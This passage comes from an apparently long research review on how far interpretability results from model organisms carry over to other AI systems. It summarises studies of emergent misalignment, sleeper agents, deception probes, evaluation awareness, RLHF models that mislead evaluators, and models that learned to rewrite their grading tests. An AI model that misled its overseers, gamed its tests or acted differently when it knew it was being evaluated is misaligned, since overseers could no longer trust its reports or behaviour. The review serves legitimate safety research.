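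Nadaf concludes that the fine-tunes use a structure that was already in the original model. The index alone can't show this, because three fine-tunes could each build the same new structure. The evidence comes from experiments that start with the original model. Nadaf had it read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Only the prompt differed, so the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker it described. Nadaf summarised this difference as four directions for each of four topics, and the sets for different topics overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

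Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations throughout training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, which had no harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random direction had no effect.

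Nadaf suggests that, before fine-tuning, the model already had a compressed representation of what sort of author is writing. Bad advice is evidence of a bad author, so fine-tuning on it shifts that representation toward a bad author on every topic. If so, the researchers who made the model misbehave did not create the representation, and a model that went wrong in ordinary training could be using it too.

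The experiments leave room for doubt, as Nadaf acknowledges. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the procedure may have removed its ability to portray any bad character. Removing them from an organism that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other mechanisms may also produce it. The original model had already been through chat training, and nobody has checked whether the structure existed beforehand. If chat training produced it, a successor with different chat training might not have it.

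*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) provides some evidence from other models. It used sparse autoencoders on several models and found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened the same kinds of features in all of them, including features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal and empathetic language became weaker. The features match across models by the category of their labels, which is a looser match than having the same directions.

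### Whether the fine-tunes share a circuit

Different components can move models in the same direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for these components in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three times, on the same three kinds of harmful advice.

For each of the three organisms, they averaged the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to get a misalignment direction. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the organism into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations in that direction. They ranked 368 heads by this shift and kept the top five for each organism. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in all three lists. If the lists were random, the chance of any head appearing in all three would be about 1 in 1,000.

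To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each organism's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. They compared the resulting share of misaligned answers with the share when they did this to random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Organism unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
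| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one organism into another. The transplants restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving organism's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The researchers conclude that the organisms share components that contribute to the misbehaviour and are partly interchangeable. They don't claim to have found a complete circuit, and the medical organism kept more than half its misalignment after the replacement.

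As a control, Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a fourth model on harmless medical advice. Replacing the five heads they had replaced in the medical organism barely changed the control's preference for misaligned answers. But they did not report which heads would rank highest in the control, so some of the three shared heads may be ones that any fine-tuning of the original model changes a lot. The behavioural tests also used only nine prompts.

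The two studies agree, but they don't independently confirm each other because they used the same three topics and two sizes of the same model family. Haseeb and Tahir also chose heads by how much they contribute to a direction, so their method would have missed components that cause misalignment in some other way. Nobody has tested whether the heads in the smaller model write to a counterpart of Nadaf's directions. In both studies, interventions on finished organisms removed only part of the misalignment.

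Both also compare models derived from a single base model, which makes agreement much more likely than between separately trained networks. The findings are most useful for a model fine-tuned from the same base, and give little reason to expect the same heads to matter in a successor trained from scratch.

### The recipe changes the reading

A more direct way to test the objection is to install one behaviour by several methods and see whether interpretability tools work equally well on all the resulting models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using models of about 1 billion parameters and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and tuned each so that the quirk appeared about equally often.

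The tools' success varied widely between organisms that behaved almost identically. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the data the developer had used for a normal stage of training, instead of adding it afterwards. This often produced organisms that were harder to read. Organisms that had learned the quirk by imitating another organism's answers were generally much harder still. Otherwise, no method consistently produced organisms that were easy or hard to read across quirks, tools and models.

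The team was following up on *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Szablewski and colleagues recount that in that work, amplifying the average difference in activations between an organism and its original model was often enough to reveal the quirk. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the method less effective.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check more than whether the behaviour is present. They propose three checks:

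- The organism shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- It is still about as capable as the original model, both on knowledge tests and in conversation.
- Its written reasoning and its activations look natural, so that a judge cannot tell its reasoning from the original model's and its activations on unrelated text do not give away what it was trained on.

Many published organisms would do badly on some of these. One collection of organisms with hidden decision rules scored 86% of the original model's level for conversation but only 47% for natural reasoning. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of on examples to imitate, recovered much of the loss.

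Results on the checks also correlated with what interpretability tools found. Across 19 of the quirky organisms made by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, showed the quirk more clearly when the organism had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues trained their own organisms with biases in medical reasoning. The Jacobian lens showed more of the racial bias in organisms that were more accurate (0.49), but less of the gender bias in organisms that were better at conversation (−0.40).

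An organism that fails the checks may therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is. Wang and colleagues note that their results are correlations, and that training organisms to pass the checks could produce models that pass without being realistic.

Szablewski and colleagues judge realism mainly by how the model acquired the behaviour, and often found more realistic organisms harder to interpret, whereas Wang and colleagues judge it by how little the training damaged the model, and sometimes found more realistic organisms easier to interpret. A model that came to misbehave by itself would be realistic in both senses, so we cannot tell from these results whether tools would work better or worse on it than on a typical organism.

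### Models that learned to cheat or mislead

Few studies have looked at the same structure in a model trained to misbehave and in one that wasn't. The most direct comparison is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. In this study, it made the model's wrong answers more convincing, although nobody had trained the model to mislead. Human evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers on one set of reading questions, up from 41% before RLHF, and 48% on programming problems, up from 30%.

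The study then applied a strengthened version of Anthropic's probe to a sleeper agent and to the RLHF model. It worked well on the sleeper agent, but on the RLHF model it was not much better than guessing, even with the best of many settings. This is direct evidence that success on a model organism may not carry over to models that misbehave by themselves. But the RLHF model might have argued persuasively for answers that it represented as correct, in which case there was no deception for the probe to find. The comparison doesn't show whether this happened or the probe missed real deception.

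*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) had more success with reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward without doing the intended task. Wu and Tang trained two small models on programming problems and let them edit the tests that graded their answers, without prompting them to do so. Both learned to rewrite the tests. The setting is still artificial, but the training data contained no examples of cheating for the models to copy.

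Before this training, Wu and Tang had used pairs of everyday sentences to find directions for shortcut-taking, deception, and evaluation awareness. When they repeated the procedure on the trained models, the directions were almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The shortcut direction separated cheating from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for unrelated properties such as formality scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

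This fits Nadaf's idea that new misbehaviour can draw on representations a model already has. But the deception direction tracked the cheating only weakly and inconsistently. A team that had prepared a deception detector for these models would have been monitoring the wrong concept, even though rewriting the tests looks deceptive to an outsider.

Some evidence links reward hacking to the structures found in emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. This feature was more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to hack its rewards than in a comparison model, although the reward hacker gave no misaligned answers on the study's main test. It did behave worse on other tests, such as those for deception about tools and sabotage of oversight. The feature's activity was therefore a sign of some misbehaviour, but not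 of broad misalignment.

Emergent misalignment may also be a poor model of what reward hacking leads to. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning alone to train two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, to cheat. The models cheated often but showed almost no broader misalignment, whereas fine-tuning the same models on bad examples did make them broadly misaligned. The two training methods therefore led to different behaviour, whether or not they also led to different internal structure.

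Other teams have had different results. Yudelson and Ivanov report that an earlier Anthropic study found strong misalignment after reinforcement learning in models first trained on documents about the cheats. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites another study that produced emergent misalignment in open models through reinforcement learning. So it is unclear how often ordinary training leads to the condition that the best-studied model organisms represent.

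### When an organism is evidence about natural cases

Any model organism can support a warning that a network of its kind can contain a certain mechanism, but it doesn't indicate how likely ordinary training is to produce that mechanism.

The claim that a model that misbehaves by itself would use the same structure needs more support. The best evidence is finding the structure in the model before anyone installs the behaviour, as Nadaf did, and as Wu and Tang did. Otherwise, the structure should appear when the behaviour is installed in several ways that differ in the respect that raises the suspicion. For example, if the worry is that sleeper agents have triggers at all, varying the trigger does not help. The structure should also be absent, or much weaker, in a model fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind. Neither study of shared structure fully tested this last condition, since Nadaf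 compared the sharing index only with random adapters, and Haseeb and Tahir did not rank the heads of their harmless model.

To support the claim that a detector would work on a natural case, the model organism should also pass checks like those of Wang and colleagues. These checks matter even when a tool fails, because it may miss a behaviour in a damaged organism that it would have found in an intact one. But passing them doesn't show that a natural case would be as easy to read, so the detector also needs to be tested on at least one model that acquired the behaviour without anyone installing it.

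In the running example, a team that has tested its deception probe only on model organisms can report only that the probe detects the kinds of deception researchers have installed. Reward hackers like those of Wu and Tang are a practical next test for the probe. They take few resources to produce, and an observer can detect their cheating by checking whether they have changed the tests.

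## What can justify a claim about a system nobody has examined

A team may test its deception probe on many models, yet write its safety report about a different one. It may be unable to test the probe on that model because the model is still being planned, its developer keeps the activations private, or it has never produced a lie that researchers could label. Biologists face the same problem when they draw conclusions about people from experiments on rats, as do economists when they expect a policy that worked in one country to work in another. Philosophers of science have asked what could justify such inferences, and much of what they say applies to neural networks.

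### The extrapolator's circle

Aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause liver cancer in rats. To conclude that they also cause it in people, we have to assume that people resemble rats in the relevant ways. We could test that assumption by finding out how aflatoxins affect people, but then we would no longer need the evidence from rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem, called the extrapolator's circle, in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

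Steel was answering critics of animal research. LaFollette and Shanks argue in *Causal Disanalogy II* that evolutionary theory gives reason to expect causally relevant differences between species, and that findings in fields such as toxicology, virology and stroke research confirm this. They conclude that animals are not strong causal models of human disease.

A researcher could assume that a finding carries over unless there is a reason to doubt it, which Steel calls simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest where researchers know least. A team that had never examined the successor model would have no specific reason for doubt, so it could cite its existing probe as evidence about that model.

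### Comparing only the stages that matter

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source as a chain of stages. They then compare source and target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ and where a difference would change the conclusion. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, writes the chain for aflatoxin like this:

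exposure → X → A → Z → B → E → cancer

Suppose that species are most likely to differ at stages Z and E, and that exposure can affect cancer only through E. Researchers then need to check only whether exposure changes E in people as it does in rats. If it does, any differences at the earlier stages were too small to stop the effect, so researchers don't need to identify them.

The real case went roughly this way. Aflatoxin causes cancer in rats but not in mice, so it mattered which of them people resemble. All three species begin to break the poison down similarly. In the next phase, mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and people do not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same type of mutation as the cells of exposed rats. Researchers could conclude that rats were the better guide without deliberately exposing anyone. (Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Julian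 Reiss, doubts that they really escaped the circle.)

The copy suppression heads show how the method could work on networks. Removing them would help GPT-2 Small but harm Pythia, because the heads receive different inputs. Someone considering the same edit to Pythia could check the scores of the two names just before the heads act, see that both were already high, and decide against it, without mapping the rest of the circuit. But researchers know to check that stage only because they have already analysed both models.

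A plausible choice of stage can also be wrong. A team that compared only the angle between two models' directions might discard a good probe, because Tsatsos's probes still worked after the direction had turned.

Khosrowi points out that the aflatoxin researchers already knew the mechanism in animals, that the effect varied between species, and which difference in the mechanism caused that variation. For deception probes, researchers know mainly that results vary between models. Kumar's role-play probe worked fairly well on belief contradictions in one Gemma model but ranked them the wrong way round in a larger one. Nobody has established why, so researchers don't know what to compare in a third model.

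A deception direction is also a poor candidate for stage E, because a model may be able to deceive without it. For example, removing Nadaf's directions from an already misaligned model organism left most of the misalignment in place, so the remaining misalignment must have been produced without them. All the activations in a layer would qualify, because the later layers compute only from them, but comparing all of them would save little work.

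Khosrowi's main objection concerns prediction. Policy makers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody in the target has tried. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the toxins and developed cancer, and the open question was whether aflatoxin or hepatitis B, which many of them also had, was responsible. He gives the example of free bed nets, which protect against malaria only if people hang them over beds instead of fishing with them. Where nobody has ever had a net, there is no data on how people use nets to compare with data from the trial site. Researchers have the same problem with a successor that has not yet deceived anyone, because they have no lies whose activations they could compare with those from the source model.

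Researchers can still test parts of the mechanism separately, as they could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes. They could check whether the successor's activations distinguish true statements from false ones in text it reads but did not write. But Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a probe trained on other writers' text can raise many false alarms on the model's own answers, which limits what this check can show. Khosrowi also suggests asking local people how they would use the nets, but a model's account of how it would behave is weak evidence if the worry is that it deceives.

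### Reweighting for different conditions

Sometimes the network stays the same and only the conditions of use change. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who work on the mathematics of causation, developed a theory of when an effect measured in one population determines the effect in another, which they call transportability. One of its simplest results is this formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

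- *y* is the outcome, for example that the model deceives the user.
- do(*x*) means that a researcher brings *x* about, for example by removing a direction from the activations, and does not merely observe it.
- *z* is a condition that changes the effect, such as the type of prompt, and Σ_z means adding up over all such conditions.
- P refers to the source and P\* to the target, so P\*(*z*) is the share of prompts of type *z* in the target.

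In words, researchers take the result for each type of prompt from the source and weight it by how common that type is in the target. Suppose a team removes a direction and finds that this cuts deception by 40 percentage points on prompts of type A but by only 5 on type B. The team's test set was 80% type A, while users of the deployed model send 80% type B. Applying the formula once with the direction in place and once without it gives the following (invented) figures:

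| | Type A | Type B | Test set (80% A, 20% B) | Deployment (20% A, 80% B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, direction intact | 60% | 15% | 51% | 24% |
| Deception, direction removed | 20% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Reduction | 40 points | 5 points | 33 points | 12 points |

The reductions follow directly from the weights:

test set: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33

deployment: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12

A report that promised a reduction of 33 points in deployment would overstate the effect almost threefold, although every measurement behind it was correct.

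The same weighting applies to detection rates. In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, spontaneous lies were rare, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught only 2% of them. If nearly all lies in deployment are spontaneous, we should expect the probe to catch close to 2% of lies there, whatever its average over the test set.

The formula assumes that removing the direction has the same effect on a given type of prompt in the target as in the source. The types must therefore capture every condition that changes the effect and differs in frequency between the two. Khosrowi objects that this handles only differences in frequency, while populations can also differ in which causal links exist and how strong they are. In one of his examples, extra teaching helps pupils in one place review what they have learned, but elsewhere classmates look down on pupils who need it, and those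 pupils' results suffer. Reweighting by how many pupils receive extra teaching would then make the prediction worse.

This assumption is in doubt when we extrapolate from one network to another. The copy suppression heads have opposite effects on the same kind of sentence in GPT-2 Small and Pythia, so no reweighting of sentences would correct the prediction. The formula is much more useful for the same network in new conditions than for a successor trained from scratch.

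It also fails when the target includes a condition that the source never did. Suppose that half the deployed model's work consists of long tasks with software tools (type C), which the team never tested, and that 10% of prompts are type A and 40% type B. The sum is then

0.1 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × ? = 6 + 0.5 × ?

and nothing in the source supplies the missing number. Removing the direction could in principle eliminate deception on type C or cause it every time, so the overall effect could be anything from a reduction of 56 points to an increase of 44. A team can narrow this range only by testing the model on type C or by having some other reason to think that type C resembles A or B.

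### Extending a trend

To predict a property of a model larger than any tested, researchers can measure that property in models of increasing size and extrapolate the trend. The best-known attempt concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of the fact that it is being tested, which could let a model behave well only during tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) claimed that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, which would let researchers forecast the behaviour of larger models.

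The study covered 15 models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, it used 203 contrasting examples to find a direction in the model's activations from deployment to testing. One of the examples asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. The study then measured how well the direction separated 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use. Each model's score was the distance between the AUROC at its best layer and 0.5.

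The scores rose with size, but the evidence for a power law is thin. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent or measure of fit. A later reanalysis put the correlation between score and size at 0.60, so size accounts for about 36% of the variation. The paper also left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because their training data reportedly included benchmark questions. A rising power law also could not continue indefinitely, because this score cannot exceed 0.5.

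*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeats the measurement on 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

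No family shows a steady rise, and in Gemma 2 the score falls with size. Manek also tested whether the Qwen models had memorised the benchmark and found no sign of it, which weakens the reason for leaving them out. These results count against a law that holds for every family, but they do not show that the original study's measurements were wrong, because it used mostly different models.

The results of both studies may reflect the prompts more than the models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) combined six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, making 36 pairs. The task itself was identical to the byte in every case. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. In one comparison, changing only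 the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

Four models are very few for a correlation, but the pattern is not just noise, because a pair's trend was much the same on separate halves of the test prompts. Two other model families also produced trends in both directions, although most pairs gave a positive one. Differences between the models themselves accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. The way each model responded to each wording accounted for much more, so averaging over many wordings would help, but adding test prompts would make little difference.

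Noël concludes that wording explains why the two earlier studies disagree. That is probably not the whole explanation, because both appear to have used the same 203 examples. They used different models and perhaps processed the examples differently. Noël found that processing details, such as which tokens to average over and how to format the prompt, could matter even more than wording.

The 400 test prompts are also a problem. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, largely because the test items were multiple-choice questions. In the four Qwen models that Noël checked, a direction built from shuffled labels, which carries no information about testing, reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same concern about an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where probes may respond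 to a prompt's layout rather than its context. There may still be a real signal, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova that recovered one by training on pairs that separated format from context.

The original trend remained after one correction. Choosing the best of many layers inflates the score even for a meaningless direction. When Noël subtracted this effect, the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The check with shuffled labels would have been more demanding, but Noël could not run it on these models with the material available. The trend may therefore be real for the models in the study. It is not a sound basis for forecasts about a larger model, since a different choice of wording might have reversed the forecast.

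### Writing the prediction down first

Researchers can test a method of extrapolation more directly by using it to predict what they will find inside a new model, recording the prediction, and then looking. For the deception probe, a team might predict that a probe refitted with 1,000 labelled answers will reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on spontaneous lies, that it will work best in the middle third of the layers, and that removing its direction will cut deception by at least 20 points. The team should also record the prediction from a cruder method, such as assuming no change from the last model, because a correct prediction is weak evidence for a method if a cruder one would have produced it too.

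This partly avoids the circularity. The team examines the target, so it no longer needs the source to draw a conclusion about that model. But each success or failure is evidence about the method, and the team can use that evidence when it considers the next model, which it has not examined.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, carried out a test of this kind on 20 models from five families. They trained probes for six tasks, including judging whether a statement is true and spotting harmful requests inside a jailbreak. To stop probes from relying on telltale words, they used pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. One pair states that a man served in the United States Army (true) and in the Marine Corps (false). They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC and found that, with a million labelled examples, it follows

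error = *A* × *N*^(−α)

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. For judging truth in the Qwen 2.5 family, with a probe that reads all layers, *A* is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling of size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. For the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.059, and the measured error was 0.056.

That figure measures only how well the curve fits. To test the law's predictions, Wu and Wei fitted the formula to at least three of the smallest models in a family and recorded a prediction for the next size before measuring it. They also predicted how the error would fall as the number of labels grew. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models already measured was within 0.02 in only 54% of cases. The law's predictions were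 more accurate when more sizes were available. With a million labels on Qwen 2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three models, and 10 of 12 when it used six.

A margin of 0.02 is less impressive when the error is small. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the predicted error was 0.065, so a miss of 0.02 would be almost a third of it. The law also has to be fitted separately to each model family. Doubling a model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral 3, and the law can't be used to predict the factor for a new family.

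The predictions concern how well a newly trained probe will do on examples like its training data. They do not cover reusing an old probe, moving from instructed to spontaneous lies, or the mechanism the probe reads. None of the six tasks involves a model that deceives on its own initiative. Even in the sycophancy task, the label depends on whether the user's claim is false, so a probe could succeed by recognising falsehood. All 20 models were base models, whereas a deployed successor will usually have had further training. The study is good evidence that the refitting procedure carries over to the next size in a family, with a known margin of error, but it does not support the other premises.

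Predictions about mechanisms are rarer in the work covered here. The closest example is the study that used a circuit from GPT-2 Small to make accurate predictions about GPT-2 Medium. Noël also wrote down two predictions about probe scores before reading the relevant data from two further model families. The prediction that differences in prompt formatting would matter more in larger models was wrong, but the one about which way the score would move in the sixth of the Qwen3 models was correct.

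A record of this sort has to be long before it supports much confidence. A method that is right only 74% of the time will still get ten predictions in a row right about one time in 20, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Ruling out a success rate below 95% by the same standard would take 59 correct predictions in a row. Even then, the record applies to the next model only if that model differs from its predecessors no more than they differed from one another.

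### Mechanisms, tasks or regularities

Researchers disagree about which kind of knowledge is most likely to hold for future systems. Some, including Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to understand networks as completely as possible. The best argument for this approach is that someone who can explain why a mechanism works can also tell when it will stop working. For instance, someone who knew what the copy suppression heads respond to could work out that removing them might not help Pythia. Steel's method also requires researchers to know the mechanism, so that they can choose which stages to compare. Reweighting requires them to know which conditions change the effect.

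In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott suggests that progress will consist of working out how a model's defining properties, such as its architecture, size and training data, lead to particular mechanisms. With enough of this knowledge, researchers could predict some of a network's internal structure from its specification. This is the only approach that could give an answer about a system that does not exist yet and differs in kind from today's.

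Nobody is close to such an understanding of a large model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his team published in December 2025, describes near-complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach. The obstacles include features that share the same neurons, sparse autoencoders whose reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers switch one off. The team does not rule out that near-complete reverse-engineering will eventually succeed, but it is no longer their main goal.

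Nanda's team instead recommends choosing a concrete task on a current model that resembles the problem expected in future ones, and keeping whichever method solves it. Their main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations and found misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases, after ordinary tests had shown none. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, and their direction came from a single pair of prompts, but it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years.

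Testing a plausible theory on a task can also show that it is wrong. The team had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data because those features are easier to interpret. When researchers tested this prediction, it turned out to be mostly false.

Predicting how a method will do on future models from its success on a current task, though, is close to simple induction. The method worked on this model, so the team expects it to work on the next unless something important changes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a task may resemble the real problem only on the surface, as when a lie detector catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Noël's results suggest that success can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Directions for evaluation awareness built from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of only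 0.37, so a different pair of prompts might not have worked on Sonnet 4.5, and the pair that did may not work on its successors. The approach is strongest when the new model is similar to the old one and the team repeats the task on it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think it is a mistake to search for circuits or hope for a complete explanation. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. The details of such complex systems vary while larger patterns persist, so they think researchers should look for rules at the level of those patterns. They point out that a model often behaves much as before after researchers remove entire layers. They also argue that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture a model whose weights take up terabytes, because otherwise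 developers could replace the model with something far smaller.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because it applies to an explanation of everything a model does, and a safety claim may need an explanation of only one behaviour. For example, there is a short account of how a model continues a repeated sequence, and it does not make the rest of the model redundant.

The laws that Wu and Wei found are good support for the main idea. They hold for five model families and two probe designs, although nobody has explained why, and they gave useful predictions about models not yet measured. The trend in evaluation awareness is a warning, because it also looked like a simple regularity until researchers varied the prompts. Such regularities also describe averages, so a law about average probe error doesn't predict which lies a probe will miss. It leaves out the unusual cases in which risks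 often arise, which is the same criticism Hendrycks and Hiscott make of mechanistic explanations.

A regularity that has passed tests on earlier sizes in a familiar model family is the most reliable guide to how well a refitted probe will work on the next size. A recent success on a similar task is a better guide to which intervention to try on a close successor. Neither kind of evidence has a track record with systems built or trained in a new way. Knowledge of mechanisms could in principle fill that gap, but researchers currently understand too few of them.

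### Examining every new model instead

If AI agents could analyse each new model before its release, nobody would need to draw conclusions about it from an older one. Analysing a multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla took months of intensive work, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott, but Google DeepMind reports that agents can now carry out some investigations.

Much of this is right for a developer with access to the successor. Researchers can copy a network, run it as often as they like and intervene anywhere in it, which biologists cannot do with people. Testing the refitted probe directly gives better evidence than any argument from the previous model, and automated tests that took little effort to run would remove many reasons for relying on such arguments.

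An automated analysis also relies on extrapolation, because its users have to assume that tools validated on earlier models work on the new one. Karvonen and colleagues found that their tools did little to help an agent predict a model's behaviour, but they could measure this only because they used questions whose answers they could check. The answers to the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether a model has a hidden aim, usually can't be checked, so confidence in a tool has to come from how it performed on other models.

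Trott distinguishes research that describes individual cases from research that draws general conclusions from a sample, and he counts interpretability as mostly the second kind. Automation makes it much faster to describe individual networks. A thousand such descriptions would be an excellent sample, but someone would still have to work out which findings depend on the architecture, the training data or the random seed before drawing conclusions about a network nobody has examined.

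An analysis also covers only the inputs the agents try and the version of the model they examine. The deployed model will receive other inputs, and its developer may train it further, so a claim about its behaviour in use still goes beyond what anyone has observed.

Before training begins, when there are no activations to examine yet, a developer has to decide whether to build the model, how to secure it during training, and how many labelled examples to collect for its monitors. Wu and Wei's laws can help with the last decision because they require measurements only from smaller models.

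## How greater capability and further training break the link

The fourth premise is that a finding about the target stays true as the developer trains the model further and deploys it. Suppose the team in the running example refits its deception probe to the successor in March, and the probe works well. In April the developer fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations, and in June it starts training a larger version. Whether the March result still holds depends on what the training changed.

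### A network that changes its method

The clearest case of one mechanism replacing another is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic-like tasks. In a simplified example, a network learns addition on a twelve-hour clock by training on 100 of the 144 (12 × 12) possible sums. It may soon get all 100 right but do no better than guessing on the other 44, because it has memorised the answers. With much longer training, accuracy on the unseen sums can rise to nearly 100%. By then the network computes its answers, for instance by treating the hours as angles and adding them. A common explanation for the change is that training also penalises large weights, and a general rule needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

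A researcher who examined the network early in training could correctly report that it looks up its answers and does not arrange the numbers in a circle. Both statements would later become false, but accuracy on the 100 training sums would stay perfect, so anyone who tracked only that accuracy would miss the change.

It is unclear how often large language models replace a mechanism so completely. In Pythia, different heads took over parts of a task while the algorithm stayed much the same. But a large model's behaviour can change just as late in training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws and tested them at regular intervals for emergent misalignment. After 8 of about 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, but its answers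 to unrelated prompts were not significantly worse than those of a copy trained on secure code. By the end, it scored about 3 points worse than the copy on a 10-point scale of alignment.

The tests covered only the model's outputs, so they don't show whether training had formed a new mechanism or, as Nadaf's experiments would suggest, strengthened a representation the model already had. In either case, a correct report that the model was not broadly misaligned would have been out of date within about 30 training steps. The timing is also hard to predict. In two runs of the same Qwen model that differed only in the random seed, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 in one and step 12 in the other.

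### Hazards that appear only in larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein also compared GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how much worse the copy trained on insecure code behaved than the copy trained on secure code. The correlation between this difference and model size was 0.67. The difference was near zero in the smallest models, and the trend came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the copy trained on insecure code scored about 1 point better.

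If a hazard appears only above a certain model size, a team that studied only small models could correctly find no hazard in them and still be wrong about a large successor. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, although the trend was not statistically significant. Extrapolating from that range would have predicted the wrong direction of change for larger models.

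Thirteen models are a weak basis for a threshold, though. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.67 in a sample of 13 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.89, so size might explain anything from 4% to 80% of the variation. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but some are base and chat versions of the same network. The largest models are two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, one Qwen model and GPT-4o, whose size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate.

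The figure of 200 billion also depends on Schreiber and Goldstein counting an effect as consistent only if it was statistically significant in both of two runs. The effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama was significant in only one run, so it did not count, but it averaged about 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model.

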